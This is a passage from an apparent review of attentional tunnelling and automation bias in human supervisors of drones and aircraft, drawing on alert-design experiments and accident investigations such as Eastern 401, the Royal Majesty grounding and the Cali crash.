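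The cues also depend on a well-calibrated eye tracker. In *Eyes on the Mission*, the researchers could not calibrate it properly for two of the 25 participants and excluded those participants' missions with cues, so the results describe the system only when the tracker works. In service, a badly calibrated tracker might place the operator's gaze in the wrong area, so that the system shows cues for events the operator has seen and hides cues for events the operator has missed. Sound and touch alerts also need adjusting to the person. Graham and Cummings dropped one participant with hearing loss who could not tell a small course deviation from a large one by ear.

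Annoyance is a poor guide to whether an alert works. Most people in the touch study preferred the threshold wristband and disliked the continual buzzing. Some thought the buzzing slowed them down, although they were faster with it. Their sessions were short, however. In the sound experiment, some participants called the continuous noise fatiguing, and Air Force pilots said they would not want to listen to it for hours every day. As a compromise, several people in the touch study suggested a wristband that stays still until a drone is clearly off course, then buzzes harder as the drone drifts further.

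Software could go beyond alerts and tell operators what to attend to next. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, used a model of a simulated search-and-rescue mission to calculate which robot an operator should deal with at each stage. They concluded that such predictions should guide operators rather than dictate to them, because small changes in the situation can make the model much less accurate.

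Operators may also come to depend on an alert that works well. Most participants in the sound experiment said they relied mainly on the sounds and did not look for course deviations until they heard one. Some people in the touch study likewise waited for a signal before checking the screen. This is efficient while the alert works, but responses can be much slower when it fails. Donmez and colleagues removed very slow responses, which took more than half a minute when people typically needed only a few seconds. Most of these came from people whose vest had malfunctioned or who could barely feel it.

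Some dependence on alerts may still be worthwhile. Suppose an operator who checks the map regularly misses 20 per cent of new threats, and an alert misses 5 per cent. If the two kinds of miss are unrelated, an operator who keeps checking and also has the alert misses only 1 per cent. One who stops checking and waits for the alert still misses only 5 per cent, but will also miss almost any problem the designers did not think to include in the alert, such as a map that has stopped updating.

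## What accidents and incident reports can show

Accident investigations avoid two weaknesses of the simulator experiments, in which participants risked only points and many had no more than an hour or two of training. The crews in accident reports were usually experienced, and their own lives depended on what they noticed. Investigators also have months to reconstruct events from flight recorders, radio recordings and interviews.

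But an investigation has no comparison group. When a crew becomes absorbed in a fault and crashes, nobody knows how many other crews became just as absorbed and landed safely. There is also usually no record of where the crew looked. Because investigators know the outcome, any warning the crew did not act on can look like a sign of tunnelling, even if it meant little at the time.

### Four minutes on a landing-gear light

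On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is locked down failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and tried to find out whether the wheel or the light was at fault. The first officer removed the light assembly, then jammed it while putting it back. The captain helped, and sent the second officer below the flight deck to look at the wheel. An airline maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit joined in. The aircraft slowly descended into the Everglades, and 101 of the 176 people on board died.

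In *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few minutes of the flight from its data and voice recorders.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 min 48 s | The aircraft dips and begins to lose about 100 feet |
| About 4 min 20 s | A pilot corrects the loss, just after the controller asks for a new heading |
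| 2 min 40 s | Engine power falls, and the final descent begins |
| 1 min 34 s | A half-second chime signals that the aircraft is 250 feet from its selected altitude; nobody comments |
| 32 s | The controller sees a reading of 900 feet and asks how things are going |
| 7 s | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |

The NTSB concluded that the crew failed to monitor the flight instruments for the final four minutes because they were preoccupied with the light. The only fault on the aircraft was two burned-out bulbs. This is a strong case of tunnelling as Wickens defines it, because a glance at the altimeter would have taken almost no time or effort.

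Even so, the crew sometimes looked away from the light. The first officer set a new heading on the autopilot panel. The NTSB also believed one or both pilots had deliberately reduced power, probably after seeing that the aircraft was flying too fast. If so, a pilot looked at the airspeed indicator during those minutes and still missed the loss of altitude. An eye tracker might have recorded several looks at the instruments, so the crew's lapse seems closer to cognitive tunnelling than to a fixed stare.

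Both times the crew noticed a loss of altitude, they had just returned to the controls because of a conversation with the controller. The first time, they had to set a new heading. The second time, they asked to return to the airport, and the first officer noticed the altitude about 18 seconds after the controller approved the turn. Two instances are not much evidence, but they suggest that a request for action can interrupt a task even when a chime has not.

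The NTSB found that the crew did not hear the chime. The evidence is that nobody mentioned it or corrected the descent, but that would also be true if someone had heard it and dismissed it.

The pilots probably also thought the autopilot was holding their altitude. The NTSB suggested that the captain might have accidentally disengaged altitude hold by pushing on the control wheel while turning to speak to the second officer. With a working autopilot, spending four minutes on a landing-gear fault would have been much less dangerous, though the NTSB stressed that one pilot should always monitor the flight. The captain had not made sure anyone was doing so. The neglect may therefore have come from misplaced trust and a poor division of work as well as absorption in the fault.

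The captain had a brain tumour that could have reduced his peripheral vision, so he might not have seen the altimeter moving while he watched the first officer work. The NTSB rejected this medical explanation because family, friends and fellow pilots had noticed no problems. That is fairly weak evidence, since an expert had testified that people can adapt to such a slow-growing tumour without anyone noticing a change.

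### The ship that followed its map

Crews can also trust a map too much. In June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. About an hour into the voyage, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. The autopilot did not detect the change. The ship drifted about half a mile further off course every hour. It ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, but no one was hurt.

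Nobody on the Royal Majesty detected the navigation error for more than 34 hours, because the map on the bridge showed the ship following its planned route. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the NTSB concluded that the officers were "sailing the map display" instead of using buoys, lights and reports from lookouts.

The officers' position checks depended on the same faulty source. Every hour, they plotted the ship's position on a paper chart using coordinates from the GPS receiver. An alarm would have sounded if the GPS position had differed from the autopilot's estimate by more than 200 metres. After the cable failed, both estimates came from the same speed and heading instruments, so they agreed.

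The receiver did give a warning, but only a one-second series of chirps followed by two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, but the officers treated it mainly as a backup. The chief officer testified to comparing the two systems at 5 pm and 6 pm that day and finding their positions about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted steadily, the positions should have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the systems. As this case shows, an investigation can depend heavily on whose memory the investigators believe.

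A drone supervisor could face the same problem. Suppose a drone loses contact and the software keeps moving its icon along the planned route. Both displays use the same estimate, so the timeline will show the drone on schedule and the map will show it on course. Even an operator who divides attention perfectly between the displays will not notice the error.

The NTSB's *Poor Bridge Resource Management and Charting Error Led to the Striking of an Oil and Gas Production Platform* warns that electronic charts can make crews overconfident. Marine Log's *Overreliance on ECDIS seen as factor in cruise ship strike on Alaska pier* describes another case, from May 2022, that caused $2.1 million in damage (ECDIS is an electronic chart system). These findings concern how much crews trusted a display rather than how long they looked at it.

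### Which missed cues matter?

The Royal Majesty's officers missed or dismissed many signs that they were off course. From their point of view, some of these signs would have been clearer than others, which is easy to overlook when you know the ship ran aground.

| Cue | How it would have seemed to an officer who thought the ship was on course |
|---|---|
| A radar target that the chief officer took for the first buoy of the shipping lane | Normal; it appeared at the expected time, distance and bearing, though glare prevented a visual check |
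| A radio call from a fishing boat to a cruise ship at a stated position | Probably meant for another ship, because the position was about 17 miles away |
| No sign of the second buoy | Odd; the second officer had found the buoys on earlier trips |
| High red lights to port | Very odd; lights on Nantucket are not usually visible from the shipping lane |
| Blue and white water ahead | Alarming; the lane should have been deep |

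The NTSB judged that the second officer had acted reasonably in not answering the radio call, which was not urgent and came amid a conversation in Portuguese. It was much more critical of the responses to the missing buoy and the lights. This distinction depends on what the officer believed at the time, so it helps guard against hindsight.

The missing buoy also shows why a missed cue may not be a failure of attention. The second officer knew that the buoy had not appeared, but told the captain that it had. The officer explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". The officer also acknowledged the lookouts' reports of the lights and the discoloured water, but still believed that the map was right. This is automation bias, or tunnelling on a hypothesis, and prompting the officer to look around more often might not have helped.

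### Searching for a beacon behind the aircraft

In December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was running late on its way to Cali, Colombia, when the controller offered a more direct approach to a different runway. The pilots accepted after a four-second exchange. They had less than five minutes to find and read a new chart, reprogram the flight computer, descend faster than planned and check their course.

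The captain had already told the computer to fly directly to Cali. This removed the intermediate points from the display, including Tulua, the beacon where the new approach began. One of the pilots then entered "R", the chart's identifier for a beacon called Rozo, but in the computer that letter selected a beacon 132 miles from Cali. The autopilot turned the aircraft towards the mountains while it was still descending.

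The aircraft flew east for about a minute while the pilots tried to work out where they were. The captain kept searching the computer for Tulua, which was behind them. When they turned back towards the runway, a mountain was in the way. The ground-proximity alarm gave them about 13 seconds' warning, and 159 of the 163 people on board died.

The *Cali Accident Report* (Aeronautica Civil, 1996), from Colombia's aviation authority, concludes that under stress the captain's attention narrowed to repeated attempts to find Tulua, and that nobody monitored the flight path for over a minute just before the accident. But the investigators also thought the pilots were too busy, so the case fits overload as well as tunnelling.

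The voice recording suggests that the pilots were keeping track of more than the computer. In the last half-minute before the alarm, the first officer remarked that they had passed 10,000 feet, and the crew told the controller that they were at 9,000. They knew how high they were, but apparently not that there were mountains at that height. They were navigating almost entirely by a map display that did not show terrain, so looking at it more often would not have revealed the danger. The approach chart marked high ground only with dots and numbers.

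Persisting with the computer was also more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Aeronautica Civil points out that pilots often become confused by flight computers and usually resolve it by continuing to work with them. The captain had little reason to expect this time to be different. Two of the official contributing factors listed by the Aviation Safety Network were features of the computer, which dropped intermediate points from the display and used different names from the charts.

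Knowing about the danger does not seem to have been enough to prevent the Cali accident. In 1992, a Thai Airways crew flew into a mountain near Kathmandu while trying to get their bearings from a flight computer. American Airlines used that accident in its training, and Aeronautica Civil thought the Cali pilots had probably taken the course.

Neither the Cali nor the Royal Majesty investigation is fully independent evidence for theories of tunnelling, because the investigators used those theories to interpret the accidents. Both reports cite the same 1984 textbook by Wickens. Aeronautica Civil's report on Cali quotes its description of "cognitive tunnel vision", in which people under stress overlook information that contradicts their first assumption. The theory may well be right, but these accidents only partly test it.

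### Seventy-seven minutes without radio contact

In October 2009, the pilots of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 were flying from San Diego to Minneapolis when they began discussing a new system for choosing their work schedules. Both opened their laptops, against airline policy, so that the first officer could explain it. Absorbed in the discussion, they flew past Minneapolis at 37,000 feet and realised only when a flight attendant called to ask about their arrival. They turned round and landed safely.

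The aircraft was out of radio contact for about 77 minutes. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the pilots missed at least nine cockpit display messages about their position and silent text messages from the airline. The captain thought the conversation had lasted about 15 minutes. People absorbed in a task may lose track of time, but a captain who has broken the rules also has a reason to give a low estimate.

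The pilots may have been out of contact before the conversation began, so the 77 minutes of silence are not a good measure of how long it held their attention. The silence began when the first officer acknowledged an instruction to change radio frequency but apparently never completed the change. The NTSB thought he was probably interrupted while a flight attendant was in the cockpit and the captain was away.

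If the radio was still on the old frequency, the pilots could not have heard most of the controllers' later calls. They had a second radio tuned to the emergency frequency, but the NTSB could not determine why they did not respond to calls on it. They may have been distracted, the volume may have been too low, or the aircraft may have been out of range. A count of unanswered calls would therefore overstate how many the pilots ignored.

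The incident is also a poor model of a timeline drawing operators away from a map, because the laptops were not part of the job and could physically block some of the flight displays.

### What the controllers missed

In two of these cases, the air traffic controllers were in some ways more like drone supervisors than the pilots were, because each controller was watching several aircraft on a display.

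The controller handling the Eastern Air Lines flight was also responsible for five others. The controller saw the reading of 900 feet but had a reasonable alternative explanation for it, knowing that the radar system sometimes showed wrong altitudes for up to three sweeps. The controller asked the crew how things were going, received a calm reply and turned to other flights. The NTSB later recommended considering procedures to help crews when a controller sees a marked change in altitude.

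The controllers handling Northwest 188 took almost 30 minutes to realise it was out of contact. It passed through two control sectors without anyone noticing that its pilots had not checked in. The delay resembles the MAUVE case, in which a drone circled unnoticed for nearly five minutes, but the NTSB did not attribute it to controllers fixating on another task. Both sectors were changing shifts, and controllers had no standard way to record whether a pilot had made contact. Short losses of contact were also common, so the controllers were not especially worried. A mark beside each aircraft that had not checked in might have helped more than advice to scan the screen more carefully.

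### Why 23 per cent is not a rate of tunnelling

A 1996 study by Chou, Madhavan and Funk, cited by Iani and Wickens, found that poor task management was an underlying cause of 23 per cent of aircraft accidents in a ten-year period. This figure does not show how many of those accidents involved attentional tunnelling.

The 23 per cent figure covers accidents involving any kind of poor task management, so it is not the share due to tunnelling. Task management also includes starting tasks on time, putting them in the right order and remembering to finish them. The Northwest first officer's incomplete frequency change was poor task management, but it probably resulted from an interruption, which is almost the opposite of staying on one task too long. An accident can also have several causes, so better task management would not necessarily have prevented all of these accidents.

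The figure also does not show how dangerous poor task management is, because that depends on how often it occurs on flights that end safely. The table gives three hypothetical examples.

| Share of safe flights with poor task management | Risk of an accident compared with other flights |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 15 times as high |
| 10% | About 2.7 times as high |
| 23% | The same |

If crews managed their tasks badly on 23 per cent of safe flights too, accidents would be no more common on badly managed flights than on others. That is unlikely, but we cannot rule it out from accident reports alone. Investigators also look much harder for mistakes after a crash than anyone does after a normal landing, which would make poor task management seem more dangerous than it is.

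### From the laboratory to real accidents

Of the conditions Wickens links to tunnelling, fault management and complacency about automation fit the accidents better than display design does. The Eastern crew was dealing with a fault, the Cali captain was trying to make sense of a computer, and the Royal Majesty's officers trusted a system that had worked well for years. None of the four cases involved a timeline, but they give more reason to worry about an operator absorbed in repairing a schedule than about the colours or realism of the display.

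Wickens also reviews the statistical and methodological problems of generalising from laboratory tunnelling to real mishaps. One basic problem is that missing something rarely causes an accident by itself. As a rough guide, the chance of an accident on one flight is:

chance of a hazard × chance that the crew misses it × chance that nothing else prevents the accident

A large effect in the laboratory could be almost impossible to find in accident records. In the simulator, the miss rates were 52 per cent with a flight-path tunnel and 28 per cent without one. Suppose the same rates applied to real flights, an unexpected hazard arose on one flight in 100,000, and an alarm, a controller or luck prevented 99 per cent of the accidents that could follow a miss. The tunnel would then cause about one extra accident in 42 million flights. The absence of an effect in accident records would therefore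 not show that the laboratory result was wrong.

Other safeguards may be much less likely to prevent an accident than they appear, because one problem can cause several to fail at once. All four people in the Eastern cockpit were occupied with the same light. The Royal Majesty had a map, hourly position checks and an alarm, but they all depended on the same faulty position data.

Experiments may also underestimate how often people miss very rare failures. In the robotic-arm study described earlier, the decision aid failed after six trials. The Royal Majesty's GPS had been reliable for about three and a half years, which gave the ship's officers much stronger reasons to stop checking it. But experienced crews may cope better than students with ordinary work, so laboratory miss rates could instead be too high.

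In drone supervision, missed events could cause losses often enough to measure, which may narrow the gap between laboratory and field in one respect. New threat areas could appear on the map routinely rather than once in 100,000 flights, and an operator may have no colleague watching the same drones. However, losing a drone with nobody on board is much less serious than an airliner crash.
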